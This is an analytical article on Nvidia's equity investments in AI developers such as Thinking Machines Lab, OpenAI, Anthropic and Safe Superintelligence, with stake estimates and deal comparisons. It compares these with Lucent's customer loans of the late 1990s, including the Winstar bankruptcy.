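Accounts from November 6 disagree about how far the round had progressed. DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元* reported that the company had announced on November 5 that it was starting a $5 billion round. Стаценко, in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, wrote that it was still preparing to raise the money. The second account is more plausible. DoNews states that an AI model generated its item, which also covers the launch of Inkling 2 Small. Thinking Machines did announce that model on November 5, so the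 item may conflate a product announcement with a financial one. Startups also rarely announce a round before they have the money.

As of early December, there appears to be no report that the round has closed. On December 1, Sacra still listed a $12 billion valuation, although it had updated its profile to include the November model. But Sacra's total of $2 billion raised leaves out the March investment, so its figures may be incomplete.

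| Date | Event | Amount | Valuation | Nvidia's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Seed round | about $2 billion | $10 billion pre-money, $12 billion post-money | undisclosed |
| November 2025 | Talks that later failed | not reported | about $50–60 billion | not reported |
| March 2026 | Investment by Nvidia | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed |
| September 2026 | Talks, not known to have closed | $5–6 billion | at least $40 billion pre-money | about half |

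### How much of the company Nvidia might own

If the new round closes on the reported terms, Nvidia's share from that round alone would be between

$2.5 billion ÷ ($40 billion + $5 billion) ≈ 5.6 percent

and

$3 billion ÷ ($40 billion + $6 billion) ≈ 6.5 percent.

At a higher pre-money valuation of $50 billion, $2.5 billion of a $5 billion round would buy only 4.5 percent. Park (2026), in *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $40B Valuation as Nvidia Extends Its Capital Allocator*, considered it unclear whether Nvidia's money was part of the $5 billion to $6 billion or came on top of it. The difference is small, since at $40 billion pre-money, $2.5 billion would buy 5.6 percent as part of a $5 billion round and 5.3 percent on top of one.

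Nvidia's earlier investments make the total much harder to estimate. The table below shows three hypothetical combinations, excluding new shares for employees. Each assumes that Nvidia then supplies half of a $5 billion round at a $40 billion pre-money valuation, which would shrink every existing percentage stake by a ninth.

| Nvidia's seed investment | Nvidia's March investment | Stake before the new round | Stake after the new round |
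|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $250 million at $30 billion pre-money | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| $100 million | $1 billion at $20 billion pre-money | 5.6% | 10.5% |
| $300 million | $2 billion at $12 billion pre-money | 16.4% | 20.2% |

The last combination is unlikely, because $12 billion would have been a very low price for a company that had asked for $50 billion a few months earlier. A stake of roughly 7 to 12 percent after the new round seems more plausible. Until that round closes, Nvidia owns only what it bought in 2025 and March 2026, which could be as little as 1 percent. The total would also be lower if the reported $2.5 billion includes a convertible note from March, since startups sometimes count such notes toward the next round.

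### Why Nvidia's filings don't reveal the stake

Large investors in the United States file a quarterly form called a 13F, which lists their holdings of shares traded on American exchanges. *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia's August filing showed swings of $20 billion in its stakes in SpaceX and Intel. Thinking Machines is private, so its shares don't belong on that form.

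Nvidia's quarterly financial report combines its shares in private companies into one total, under the heading "non-marketable equity securities". That total changes for many reasons. If it rose by $5 billion in the quarter that included the Thinking Machines deal, Nvidia might have put $3 billion into one startup and raised the recorded value of another by $2 billion, or made ten investments of $500 million each. The total excludes money that Nvidia has promised but not yet paid, which would appear among the company's commitments, probably without the startup's name.

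The recorded value of a private holding isn't a reliable guide to its size. Under US accounting rules, a company can record such shares at what it paid and adjust the value when the startup sells similar shares at a different price. If Nvidia paid $100 million for seed shares and the new round closes at a $40 billion valuation, it could raise their recorded value to about $330 million and report the difference as a gain without selling any shares. Nvidia would also have helped set the price that produced the gain, because it would have provided half the money in the round.

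A stock market listing could reveal Nvidia's stake, because a company going public in the United States has to name the shareholders who own more than 5 percent of its voting shares. Nvidia would probably be named if the new round closes as reported, though later rounds could reduce its stake below that threshold.

### Control of the company

According to The Next Web, Murati can outvote the rest of the board on major corporate decisions. Nvidia could therefore own a fifth of the company and still be unable to replace her or force a sale. The company is also a public benefit corporation, which makes it harder for shareholders to object when it gives away something valuable, such as its model weights.

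Investors in startups often negotiate narrower protections, such as regular financial information, the right to buy enough shares in later rounds to keep their percentage stake, or a veto over the sale of the company. Whether Nvidia has any of these is not public.

Nvidia may have more influence over Thinking Machines Lab as a supplier than as a shareholder. While racks are scarce, Nvidia decides which customers get them first, and a startup that has planned its next model around a delivery date has good reason to keep Nvidia happy. This influence would weaken if racks became plentiful or the startup moved some of its work to AMD's chips.

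### What each side gains

Thinking Machines would use the new round to train models, rent computing infrastructure and hire employees, according to PYMNTS. The plan to rent is further evidence that the company doesn't intend to buy its gigawatt outright. Nvidia's backing may also reassure data center owners considering a long contract with such a young company.

The possible sales are worth far more to Nvidia than the shares. Huang put Nvidia's part of a gigawatt at about $35 billion. At a gross margin of 75 percent, Nvidia would keep about $26 billion after direct costs, roughly ten times a $2.5 billion investment. But as long as Nvidia can sell every rack it makes, the investment adds few sales, because another customer would buy the same racks. It would add more if supply caught up with demand, since some racks might go unsold without a customer that Nvidia had helped to fund.

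The shares could still bring a good return. If Thinking Machines were worth $200 billion, a 5.6 percent stake would be worth about $11 billion, before dilution from later funding rounds. Nvidia also benefits from having more AI developers to sell to, since Google, one of its large customers, designs its own AI chips and supplies them to Anthropic. Tinker creates demand for Nvidia's hardware even when customers use Tinker to train another company's model.

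These extra benefits make the $40 billion valuation weaker evidence of what the company is worth. Suppose a stake is worth $2 billion to an ordinary investor, and Nvidia expects to earn another $1 billion from the startup's orders. Nvidia could pay up to $3 billion for the stake and still break even, so it may accept a higher price than the shares alone justify. Accel sells no chips, so its willingness to lead the round at the same price would be better evidence.

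### How Nvidia could lose its money

Investors would have to expect very fast growth to pay this price. The Next Web calculated that $40 billion is between 80 and 400 times the company's annualized revenue, based on differing press reports that nobody outside the company has audited. If investors eventually value the company at 20 times revenue, it would need $2.25 billion a year to be worth the $45 billion implied by a $5 billion round. That is 4.5 times its current revenue if it now earns $500 million a year, and 22.5 times if it earns $100 million.

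Thinking Machines Lab could fall short because it publishes so much of its work. Sacra warns that competitors could use its published tools and research to build rival platforms. Published models attract customers, but the company must then compete for their business on price and service with cloud providers that have far more money.

Rivals can also hire away the researchers, who are much of what investors are paying for, without buying the company. Statsenko wrote in November that a third of the team had left. When a researcher moves to Meta or OpenAI, the new employer pays the researcher, and Thinking Machines' shareholders get nothing.

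Nvidia may have some protection if the company merely does badly. Investors in startups usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before founders and employees receive anything. Suppose the new round closes, investors have put in a total of $8 billion, and another company then buys Thinking Machines for $10 billion. A 5.6 percent stake would bring Nvidia about $560 million if it held ordinary shares, but with preferred shares it could take back the whole $2.5 billion it had paid. If the sale price were $4 billion, preferred investors with equal rights would recover half their money, and Nvidia would get $1.25 billion.

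This protection doesn't help against creditors, who are paid before every shareholder. Renting a gigawatt of computing could cost over $9 billion a year, which makes large debts more likely. If Thinking Machines commits to that much computing before it has the customers to pay for it, the deal that came with Nvidia's investment could make Nvidia's shares worthless.

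## Nvidia's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence

Before investing in Thinking Machines Lab in March 2026, Nvidia had announced deals with OpenAI and Anthropic that each combined an investment with at least a gigawatt of Nvidia hardware. It announced another such deal in July, with the startup Safe Superintelligence. The terms of the OpenAI and Anthropic deals are better known than those of the Thinking Machines deal, because Nvidia described them in filings and Anthropic has since published a prospectus. The deals differ considerably in how far Nvidia's investment depended on the hardware.

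### OpenAI's payment for each gigawatt

On September 22, 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent, an outline of a proposed deal that is usually not binding. OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed" (OpenAI, 2025). The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026 on Vera Rubin, the platform Thinking Machines later chose.

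If the payments were equal, Nvidia would invest $10 billion per gigawatt. A gigawatt costs about $50 billion, so OpenAI would have to find the other $40 billion or so elsewhere. It would also have to arrange most of the construction before Nvidia paid. The companies didn't specify whether the payments would be equal, or whether "deployed" meant delivered, installed or running.

Paying in this order limited Nvidia's risk. If OpenAI had stopped after three gigawatts, Nvidia would have invested $30 billion instead of $100 billion and sold about $105 billion of equipment, based on Jensen Huang's estimate of $35 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI would also have had a reason to keep choosing Nvidia, since a gigawatt of AMD's chips would not have released the next payment. With Thinking Machines, Nvidia committed its money before the startup had any Vera Rubin racks, though their private contract may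 still spread out the payments.

Nvidia's stake would have depended on OpenAI's valuation at each payment. If the valuation had doubled between the first gigawatt and the fifth, the fifth payment would have bought about half as much of the company as the first.

### From the letter of intent to a purchase of shares

Nvidia and OpenAI expected to settle the details within weeks. In November 2025, Nvidia warned in its quarterly filing that there was "no assurance that we will enter into definitive agreements" on "the OpenAI opportunity" (Newsio, 2025). Companies list many unlikely problems among their risk factors, so the warning alone was weak evidence of trouble. On December 2, ten weeks after the announcement, Colette Kress told an investor conference that the two companies "still haven't completed a definitive agreement" (Fortune, 2025).

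Kress also said that Nvidia's $500 billion of bookings for Blackwell and Rubin chips through 2026 did not include the agreement under negotiation with OpenAI, according to Deep News' *NVIDIA CFO Clarifies $500 Billion Chip Orders Exclude OpenAI Deal* (2025). The bookings could still include chips for OpenAI's use, because OpenAI also gets computing through partners such as Microsoft and Oracle.

Huang gave up the $100 billion figure over one weekend in Taipei. On Saturday, January 31, 2026, he told reporters that Nvidia would join OpenAI's current funding round with what might be "the largest investment we've ever made", according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia CEO Says New OpenAI Investment May Be Largest Yet* (2026). On Sunday he said the $100 billion "was never a commitment". He said OpenAI had invited Nvidia to invest up to that amount and Nvidia would decide on each round separately,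 according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2026). The letter didn't oblige Nvidia to pay, as Huang said, but he understated Nvidia's position by describing only an invitation, because the companies had written that Nvidia "intends to invest".

By March OpenAI had raised $122 billion at a post-money valuation of $852 billion, according to anintent, a blog that cites TechCrunch. At that price, each $10 billion bought about 1.2 percent of the company. Huang hadn't said how much Nvidia invested. *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives Nvidia's total spending on other companies' shares from late January to late October, so the OpenAI purchase can't have been larger than that if Nvidia paid for it in that period. If it really was Nvidia's largest investment, it probably exceeded the $10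 billion Nvidia had offered Anthropic. A purchase of $30 billion, for example, would fit both limits and have bought about 3.5 percent of OpenAI. Shares bought in that round would have gained roughly 45 percent by November, when OpenAI reportedly raised money at a $1.25 trillion valuation.

Nvidia's investment in OpenAI was an ordinary purchase of shares, much simpler than the plan in the letter. Nvidia paid the same price as other investors in the round, and as far as is publicly known, OpenAI doesn't have to deploy anything to keep the money. In return, OpenAI gave up the prospect of another payment with each new gigawatt.

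In its filing for the quarter that ended on July 26, 2026, Nvidia disclosed a guaranty for a 4.25-gigawatt data center project in Piketon, Ohio, with its liability capped at $105 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*. The guaranty almost certainly covers the Ohio lease that Nvidia has backed for OpenAI, and the cap is well below Hoffman's earlier figure of $250 billion.

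Nvidia calls it a residual value guaranty. Ordinarily, the guarantor promises that an asset will be worth at least a certain amount at the end of a lease. If a truck guaranteed at $40,000 sells for $30,000 after its lease, the guarantor pays the $10,000 difference. Nvidia's guaranty covers power and transmission equipment as well as the data center. By November it made up $105 billion of the $118 billion in credit guarantees that Kress reported. Nvidia pays on the guaranty only if something goes wrong, unlike the $100 billion in the letter of intent, which it would have paid if everything had gone to plan.

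OpenAI probably won't have the first gigawatt of Vera Rubin running by the end of December. Nvidia made $20 billion from selling the new racks to all its customers in their first quarter, well short of the $35 billion Huang expects from one gigawatt. In November, Nvidia named five cloud companies it was shipping the racks to, including Microsoft and Oracle, according to secwatch.observer. OpenAI could be using some of the machines at those two companies.

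### Anthropic's agreement with Nvidia and Microsoft

In a deal on November 18, 2025, Nvidia pledged up to $10 billion, Microsoft pledged up to $5 billion, and Anthropic committed $30 billion to Azure. Anthropic was to start with a gigawatt of Nvidia's systems. *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists the deal alongside Anthropic's funding rounds.

Nvidia pays Anthropic for shares, Anthropic pays Microsoft for computing over several years, and Microsoft pays Nvidia for racks. Unlike Nvidia and OpenAI two months earlier, the three companies did not announce a payment for each gigawatt.

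Nvidia also described its Anthropic deal in firmer language than its OpenAI deal. Its November filing called the OpenAI deal an "opportunity" but reported an "agreement, subject to certain closing conditions", to invest in Anthropic. The conditions are not public. They might have been routine, such as approval by competition authorities, or related to the computing part of the deal.

### Anthropic's computing commitments

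Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, counted about $900 billion in commitments in the final prospectus a month later, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The totals may not cover exactly the same contracts, and Anthropic was also still ordering more capacity.

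Some of the largest commitments appear below. Most of the figures come from two Cape Fear Advisors newsletter articles, *Adding it Up* (2026) and *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (2026), which compare the prospectus with other companies' filings. The SpaceX figures come from Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $125.2 billion in rent over five years |
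| Google | at least $121.3 billion |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $47.2 billion through June 2033 |
| SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, more than $40 billion in all |
| Akamai | about $11.6 billion over seven years |

Anthropic's commitment to Microsoft has grown by more than half since November 2025, but it is still only about 5 percent of the $900 billion. Much of the rest is for chips that compete with Nvidia's. According to a statement published by GIC, an investor in Anthropic, the company has agreed to take five gigawatts of Google's chips through Google and Broadcom, and up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, which also designs its own chips. The gigawatt of Nvidia systems in the 2025 deal is small by comparison.

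Anthropic also uses Nvidia's chips through SpaceX. Its monthly $1.25 billion pays for Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and 300 megawatts of capacity. That works out at a little under $7.80 per GPU-hour:

$1.25 billion ÷ (220,000 GPUs × 730 hours) ≈ $7.78

SemiAnalysis put the price of a newer GB300 GPU on a six-year contract at about $4. The comparison is rough because the SpaceX contract is shorter and may include some capacity elsewhere. Still, a company willing to pay this much for Nvidia's older chips would probably have bought many of them without Nvidia's investment.

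About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year at that pace, and had grown 45 percent in three months. Mowshowitz also found that the company had $131 billion on hand before it sold shares to the public. Anthropic can therefore meet its bills for the next year fairly comfortably, but paying later ones depends on continued growth. Thinking Machines has far less revenue, so the same promise to use a gigawatt is much riskier for it.

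### The value of Nvidia's Anthropic shares

By September 2026, Nvidia was considering buying $10 billion of shares in Anthropic's public offering, according to *Nvidia may put $10bn into Anthropic's IPO* (Stanciuc, 2026). It bought the shares in a private sale alongside the offering. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had sold about 313 million shares to Nvidia and six other companies at the public offering price of $83 each. Cape Fear Advisors found in the final prospectus that Nvidia bought 120,481,927 of these shares, or 0.91 percent of the company.

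These are Class N shares, which have the same economic rights as ordinary shares but normally no vote. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes their holders as mainly "strategic business partners". The shares generally become ordinary shares when the owner sells them to an unrelated buyer.

On November 20 the stock closed at $88.91, so Nvidia's paper gain on the purchase was

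120,481,927 × ($88.91 − $83.00) ≈ $0.71 billion.

By December 4 the shares were about 45 percent above the offer price, according to a Fortune article from that month, and Nvidia's gain had grown to roughly $4.5 billion. Nvidia can't simply collect that gain, because US rules generally make investors hold unregistered shares for at least six months before selling them to the public. The buyers did not also have to sign a lock-up, a promise not to sell for a fixed period.

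Nvidia's total gain could be larger, because it may have already owned other Anthropic shares. Cape Fear Advisors inferred that the November purchase fulfilled the 2025 pledge, since both were for $10 billion. If so, waiting greatly reduced the share of Anthropic that Nvidia got for its money. Anthropic's last valuation before the pledge was $183 billion, at which $10 billion would have bought about 5 percent of the company. Nvidia might have had to invest at a higher valuation in November 2025, but hardly one high enough to reduce its share to 0.91 percent.

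Alternatively, Nvidia may have already paid some or all of the pledge and made this purchase on top of it. Osmonbekov described Nvidia as an investor in Anthropic two days before the private sale closed, though a journalist might use that word for a company that had only signed an agreement. Anthropic's list of its principal shareholders doesn't show whether Nvidia had paid, because the list is based on voting shares. If Nvidia had paid the first $10 billion in Anthropic's round of May and June 2026, at a split-adjusted $58.90 a share, those shares would have been worth about $20 billion in early December. Nvidia's total gain would then have been nearly $15 billion.

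AMD's purchase in the same private sale was more closely tied to hardware than Nvidia's. In July, AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as AMD's chips reached certain delivery and deployment milestones, and the $2.5 billion it paid in November counts toward that amount. Nvidia and OpenAI had planned a similar arrangement in 2025, but AMD and Anthropic signed a contract for theirs. No such milestones are publicly known for Nvidia's purchase.

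### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence is the most similar of the three to Thinking Machines. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, eight months before Murati unveiled her company. Like Thinking Machines, it lost a founder to Meta when Gross, then its chief executive, left in 2025. The company wants to develop superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, without the distraction of selling products first.

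On July 27, 2026, Nvidia announced that it was investing in Safe Superintelligence and would give it access to Vera Rubin GPUs. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) says the deal will increase the startup's computing by an "order of magnitude", or about tenfold. That increase is hard to interpret without knowing how much computing the startup had before. Starting from 20 megawatts, it would reach 200, and it would need to start from 100 to match Thinking Machines' gigawatt.

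The price is also unclear. SiliconANGLE cited a Bloomberg report that the deal was worth multiple billions of dollars, but that figure could cover the investment alone or include the hardware. The startup had raised more than $7 billion, and PitchBook, a data company, listed its valuation as $32 billion. If Nvidia invested $3 billion at a pre-money valuation of $32 billion, the purchase would give it 8.6 percent of the company, but it may have invested at a different valuation. Nvidia was already a shareholder, as was Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google makes competing chips.

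Investors in Safe Superintelligence have even less evidence to judge it by than investors in Thinking Machines. Thinking Machines has customers for Tinker, and anyone can test its Inkling models. Safe Superintelligence had not released a notable model or research paper by July. Nvidia said it invested after getting rare access to the company's secret research, which it judged to be making real progress. That judgment may well be right, but outsiders can't check it, and Nvidia also wanted to supply the company's computers.

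The startup has no product, so it has to pay for computing with investors' money. Renting 50,000 GPUs at $4 an hour would cost about $1.75 billion a year, so $7 billion would last four years if the startup had spent none of it and had no other costs. Sutskever told Bloomberg that the startup had research "worthy of scaling up" and called the deal a "big bet on the Vera Rubin platform". Neither he nor Nvidia appears to have explained whether the startup will buy or rent the machines. The racks reached customers in quantity only this autumn, so the startup has had little time to use them.

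### Huang and Kress on further investments

In Taipei, Huang gave his clearest public explanation of how Nvidia would invest in AI developers, saying it would decide "one step at a time" instead of promising a large sum in advance. But he also said Nvidia would invest "a great deal of money" in OpenAI, which he called one of the most consequential companies of our time. Nvidia invested in Thinking Machines five weeks later. After its agreement with Safe Superintelligence in July, Nvidia backed a €3 billion funding round for the French company Mistral in September, according to Stanciuc.

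Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to October 25, 2026, compared with $4.95 billion in the same period of 2025. The $58.1 billion includes shares in infrastructure financiers and other private companies as well as AI laboratories.

Nvidia announced that Huang gave up his board seat when he resigned, so he no longer makes these decisions. Kress told analysts on November 17 that Nvidia was willing to help finance some customers' data centers, but that it took "a lot of work to understand if those are the right types of investments". She sounded more eager to provide capital to suppliers that need to expand, and called returning money to shareholders a "super top priority". James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that he expects Kress to continue Huang's strategy with "a little more conservatism".

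Nvidia had also promised $20 billion for equity investments it had not yet made, according to the results it published that day. It didn't say whether this included the $10 billion for Anthropic. If it did, the other $10 billion covered all its remaining promises, possibly including the $2.5 billion to $3 billion under discussion with Thinking Machines if the two companies had signed an agreement by then.

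### The four deals in figures

The table shows the original terms of each deal and what is known of Nvidia's later purchases. The valuations are the latest available and are not necessarily the prices Nvidia paid.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Safe Superintelligence | Thinking Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | September 22, 2025 | November 18, 2025 | July 27, 2026 | March 10, 2026 |
| Nvidia's investment as announced | up to $100 billion | up to $10 billion | undisclosed; press report of multiple billions for the deal | undisclosed |
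| Computing | at least 10 gigawatts | 1 gigawatt at first | about 10 times its earlier capacity | at least 1 gigawatt |
| Nvidia's later investment | part of a $122 billion round | $10.0 billion in November 2026 | none known | $2.5–3 billion under discussion |
| Company's valuation | $1.25 trillion | $1.11 trillion at the offer price | $32 billion | at least $40 billion pre-money, proposed |

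## Lucent's loans to its telephone-company customers

Critics who call Nvidia's investments circular often compare them with the loans that Lucent Technologies, a maker of telephone equipment, made to its customers in the late 1990s. Lucent was part of AT&T until 1996. In the fiscal year ending in September 1999, it was the world's largest telecommunications equipment company, with revenue of $38.3 billion and 153,000 employees, according to Lazonick and March's *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies*. Within three years its sales had fallen by more than half, and it expected to recover very little of the customer loans it still held.

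### Why Lucent lent

A 1996 US law opened local telephone service to competition, and many new carriers started up. They had to build networks before they could sign up customers, and banks were wary of them. Equipment makers offered to lend them the money, and Lucent was the most aggressive of these lenders, according to Tech Monitor. Some carriers wouldn't consider a supplier's bid unless it came with a loan.

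Lucent knew the risks of lending to its customers. Leslie Rogers, who ran its customer lending in North America, told a conference in 1998 that suppliers were usually the lenders of last resort. To the shock of the company's sales team, Rogers added that "loans are not investments without repayment expectations", according to RCR Wireless' *Vendors Under Constraints to Fund Carriers*.

### Commitments and loans by year

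Lucent promised far more credit than its customers used at any one time. The table below shows totals in billions of dollars, combining loans with guarantees of customers' debts to other lenders. The 1999 commitments come from Redfield's *Lucent Technologies Research Report* (2001), which quotes Lucent's filings. The later commitments come from Lucent's *Form 10-K* (2001) and *Annual Report 2002* (2002).

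| End of September | Promised | In use | Revenue for the year | Promised, share of revenue | In use, share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 7.5 | 1.9 | 27.0 | 28% | 7% |
| 2000 | 8.1 | 2.0 | 28.9 | 28% | 7% |
| 2001 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 21.3 | 25% | 14% |
| 2002 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 12.3 | 11% | 9% |

The 1999 revenue figure used here is lower than the $38.3 billion Lucent first reported because the later accounts exclude businesses it had since sold or spun off. The 1999 commitments were 20 percent of the original figure. The lower figure is probably the fairer comparison, since the loans went to carriers and the excluded businesses mostly sold other things, such as office telephone systems and chips.

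The amount of credit in use rose by half between 2000 and 2001, while Lucent was canceling commitments. A carrier may leave its supplier's credit line unused while it can borrow elsewhere, but it will draw on the line when other lenders turn it away. Unused commitments therefore tend to become loans when lending is riskiest.

Lucent's cash flow showed early signs of strain. Lucent Technologies' *Form 10-Q* (1999) reported net income of $3.8 billion for the nine months to June 1999, including a one-time accounting gain of $1.3 billion. Over the same months, its operations used $1.3 billion more cash than they brought in, partly because customers' unpaid bills grew by $2.2 billion and inventories by nearly as much. A company can record a sale when it delivers the goods, even if the customer pays much later or not at all.

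The totals were public, but they didn't show how weak the borrowers were. Redfield, an accountant, read the commitments in January 2001 and wrote that things looked okay at first glance. He rated the shares a strong buy for investors who could tolerate risk, because the price had already fallen 84 percent from its high. Lucent's best-known borrower went bankrupt three and a half months later.

### The loans to Winstar

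In October 1998 Lucent gave Winstar Communications, which sold local and long-distance service, a $2 billion credit line to build a broadband network. The loan was secured by nearly everything Winstar owned. *In re Winstar Communications* (Sloviter, 2009), an appeals court opinion, describes the terms. Winstar had to buy 65 percent of its equipment and services from Lucent in the first year and 70 percent after that. If it bought less, it owed a surcharge of up to $3 million a year, which was very small compared with the credit line. Lucent had to finance Winstar's purchases from other companies when it couldn't supply what the network needed.

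This last term made the loan riskier than an ordinary sale on credit. Suppose Winstar borrowed $1 billion from Lucent and spent $700 million of it on Lucent equipment. At a gross margin of 40 percent, which Lucent usually reached in those years, the equipment would cost Lucent $420 million to supply. Lucent would also fund the $300 million Winstar spent with other companies, so it would spend $720 million to get $1 billion back. Ignoring interest and anything it could recover after a default, Lucent would need at least a 72 percent chance of full repayment to break even.

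In May 2000 Winstar repaid its first loan from Lucent, roughly $1.2 billion, with $1.15 billion borrowed from a group of banks and money from other investors. Lucent wanted to keep a good customer, so it opened a second credit line the same day. Winstar could borrow up to $1 billion at a time, and Lucent now had a claim only on the assets of two Winstar subsidiaries and the equipment the loan paid for, rather than on all of Winstar's assets.

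The second agreement had other protections. Winstar could not spend more than $1.3 billion a year on its network, and it had to pass any increase in its bank loans on to Lucent. If it owed more than $500 million, Lucent could demand that it refinance the debt, but doing so might have destroyed Winstar. The bankruptcy court called such a demand "the equivalent of a financial death knell" because it would have shown everyone that Winstar was in trouble.

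In late 2000 Winstar owed more than $500 million, but Lucent waited to demand repayment until Winstar had raised new money. Siemens, a Lucent competitor, lent Winstar $200 million that December, and Winstar paid $188 million of it to Lucent the same day. The following April Winstar missed about $75 million in interest payments, filed for bankruptcy and sued Lucent for $10 billion, according to *Winstar bankruptcy, lawsuit detail ugly side of vendor financing* (Gregson, 2001).

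Lucent eventually lost the $188 million as well. Under US law, a bankrupt company's trustee can usually reclaim payments to a creditor only if they were made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy, and Lucent had been paid 132 days before. The limit is a year for an "insider", a creditor with unusually close ties to the company. A judge ruled that Lucent was an insider and awarded Winstar's estate $244 million in all, CFO reported. The appeals court upheld the insider finding in 2009. Lucent had pushed Winstar into so many purchases against Winstar's own interest that the two were no longer dealing at arm's length.

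### How the loans failed

Many of the new carriers had hardly any revenue. Jato Communications, a Denver company, got a $50 million credit line from Lucent in early 1999 for nearly all its network equipment. It had $44,000 in revenue that year and lost more than $7 million, according to eWeek's *Defaults Still Haunt Lucent*. At 8 percent, interest on the full $50 million would have been $4 million a year, about 90 times Jato's 1999 revenue.

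A carrier like this could repay its lenders only with money from new investors. That was possible while share prices were rising, but prices fell in April 2000 and Jato called off its stock offering. A year later, investors no longer wanted to lend to carriers either. Lucent and TeleCorp, another of its borrowers, tried to sell $425 million of TeleCorp's debt and found no buyers, according to GlobalCapital's *No Rally In Sight For Downtrodden Telecom Sector*. Winstar's bankruptcy had just caused a sharp fall in the bonds of similar companies, which made Lucent's other loans harder to sell.

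Lucent had counted on selling its loans to banks and other investors. In September 2000 it helped set up a trust to buy some of them, but it could sell the trust no more after its credit rating was cut in February 2001. By September 2002 the trust held about $350 million in loans to five borrowers, all in default. Lucent's own insurance subsidiary had taken on the risk of losses, but an outside insurer covered those beyond the first $90 million.

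When a borrower defaulted, Lucent could lose both the loan and a customer. In fiscal 2002, one American wireless carrier that failed to repay accounted for about half of the bad-debt charges in Lucent's wireless business and about a fifth of the fall in that business's revenue, or roughly $155 million. When the Australian carrier One.Tel collapsed in May 2001, Lucent had nearly finished building the carrier's mobile network. Lucent ended up owning the network but had lost the company that was supposed to run it and buy more equipment.

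Lucent's sales also suffered when it tightened its lending. Its revenue fell 26 percent in the last quarter of 2000, and its chief financial officer, Deborah Hopkins, listed a more selective lending program among the reasons, according to InternetNews' *10000 jobs cut at Lucent*. Lucent soon needed to borrow money itself, and the Los Angeles Times' *Lucent Secures $6.5 Billion in New Financing* reported that analysts hoped the financing, arranged in early 2001, would keep its credit rating above junk.

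Other suppliers had made similar loans. Nortel, a Canadian rival, extended $150 million in credit to NETtel Communications, which went bankrupt in October 2000. The highest bid for NETtel's assets that December was $21.4 million, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*.

### Losses and the fall in revenue

Lucent charged about $1.8 billion against its profits for customer financing in fiscal 2001 and another $765 million in 2002, nearly $2.6 billion in all. Three projects, including Winstar's and One.Tel's, accounted for $1.3 billion. In fiscal 2003, Lucent recovered a net $223 million on bad debts and customer loans.

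These large losses were only about a tenth of the $27 billion that Lucent's continuing businesses lost before tax in those two years. Layoffs, closures and write-downs of assets, including companies bought during the boom, cost Lucent more than $13 billion.

Lucent's revenue fell from $28.9 billion in fiscal 2000 to $21.3 billion in 2001 and $12.3 billion in 2002. It fell to $8.47 billion in 2003 before recovering slightly, according to the Associated Press's *Lucent Posts First Profitable Year Since 2000* (2004). Most of this decline had little direct connection with the loans. Lucent mainly blamed spending cuts by big, established carriers for the decline in its largest business, equipment for wired networks, and said that customers' financial troubles mattered much less. Five large customers accounted for 40 to 45 percent of that decline each year.

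Lucent's managers have a reason to blame the market instead of their own lending, but the size of the loans supports their explanation. Customers were using $2 billion of credit in September 2000, and annual revenue then fell by $16.6 billion in two years. The $2 billion understates the sales that depended on credit because it leaves out loans already repaid, such as Winstar's first. Even if the true figure were $6 billion, it would explain little more than a third of the fall.

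The loans may have done more damage indirectly. Lucent attributed the carriers' cuts partly to excess network capacity, some of which suppliers' loans had paid for. But Lucent also made mistakes unrelated to lending. It was late with a new generation of fiber-optic equipment, and in its October 2000 profit warning it gave equal weight to weak optical sales, bad debts and falling demand for older switches, according to Computerworld's *Lucent shares hammered Q4 profit warning*.

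### The accounting case

Lucent's bad loans were separate from the accounting fraud case against it, though people often conflate the two. In May 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged that Lucent had improperly recorded about $1.15 billion of revenue in fiscal 2000, or about 4 percent of that year's revenue. The improper sales added $470 million to pre-tax income, according to the SEC (2004).

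A supplier that delivers equipment on credit and reasonably expects payment can properly record the sale, even if the customer later goes bankrupt without repaying the loan. The SEC's complaint was about sales that Lucent should have recorded later or not at all. It alleged that employees had promised customers credits and other incentives in side agreements, then hidden the agreements from the company's accountants. The SEC found such promises in at least ten transactions.

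Winstar is part of both stories, which helps explain the confusion. In September 2000 Lucent was short of its quarterly sales target and asked Winstar to buy software. The proposed purchase grew from $25 million to $135 million in less than nine days, although Winstar could use less than $20 million of the software. The two companies also agreed that Lucent would pay credits before Winstar's payment came due, in effect giving Winstar the money to buy the software, and they postdated the paperwork.

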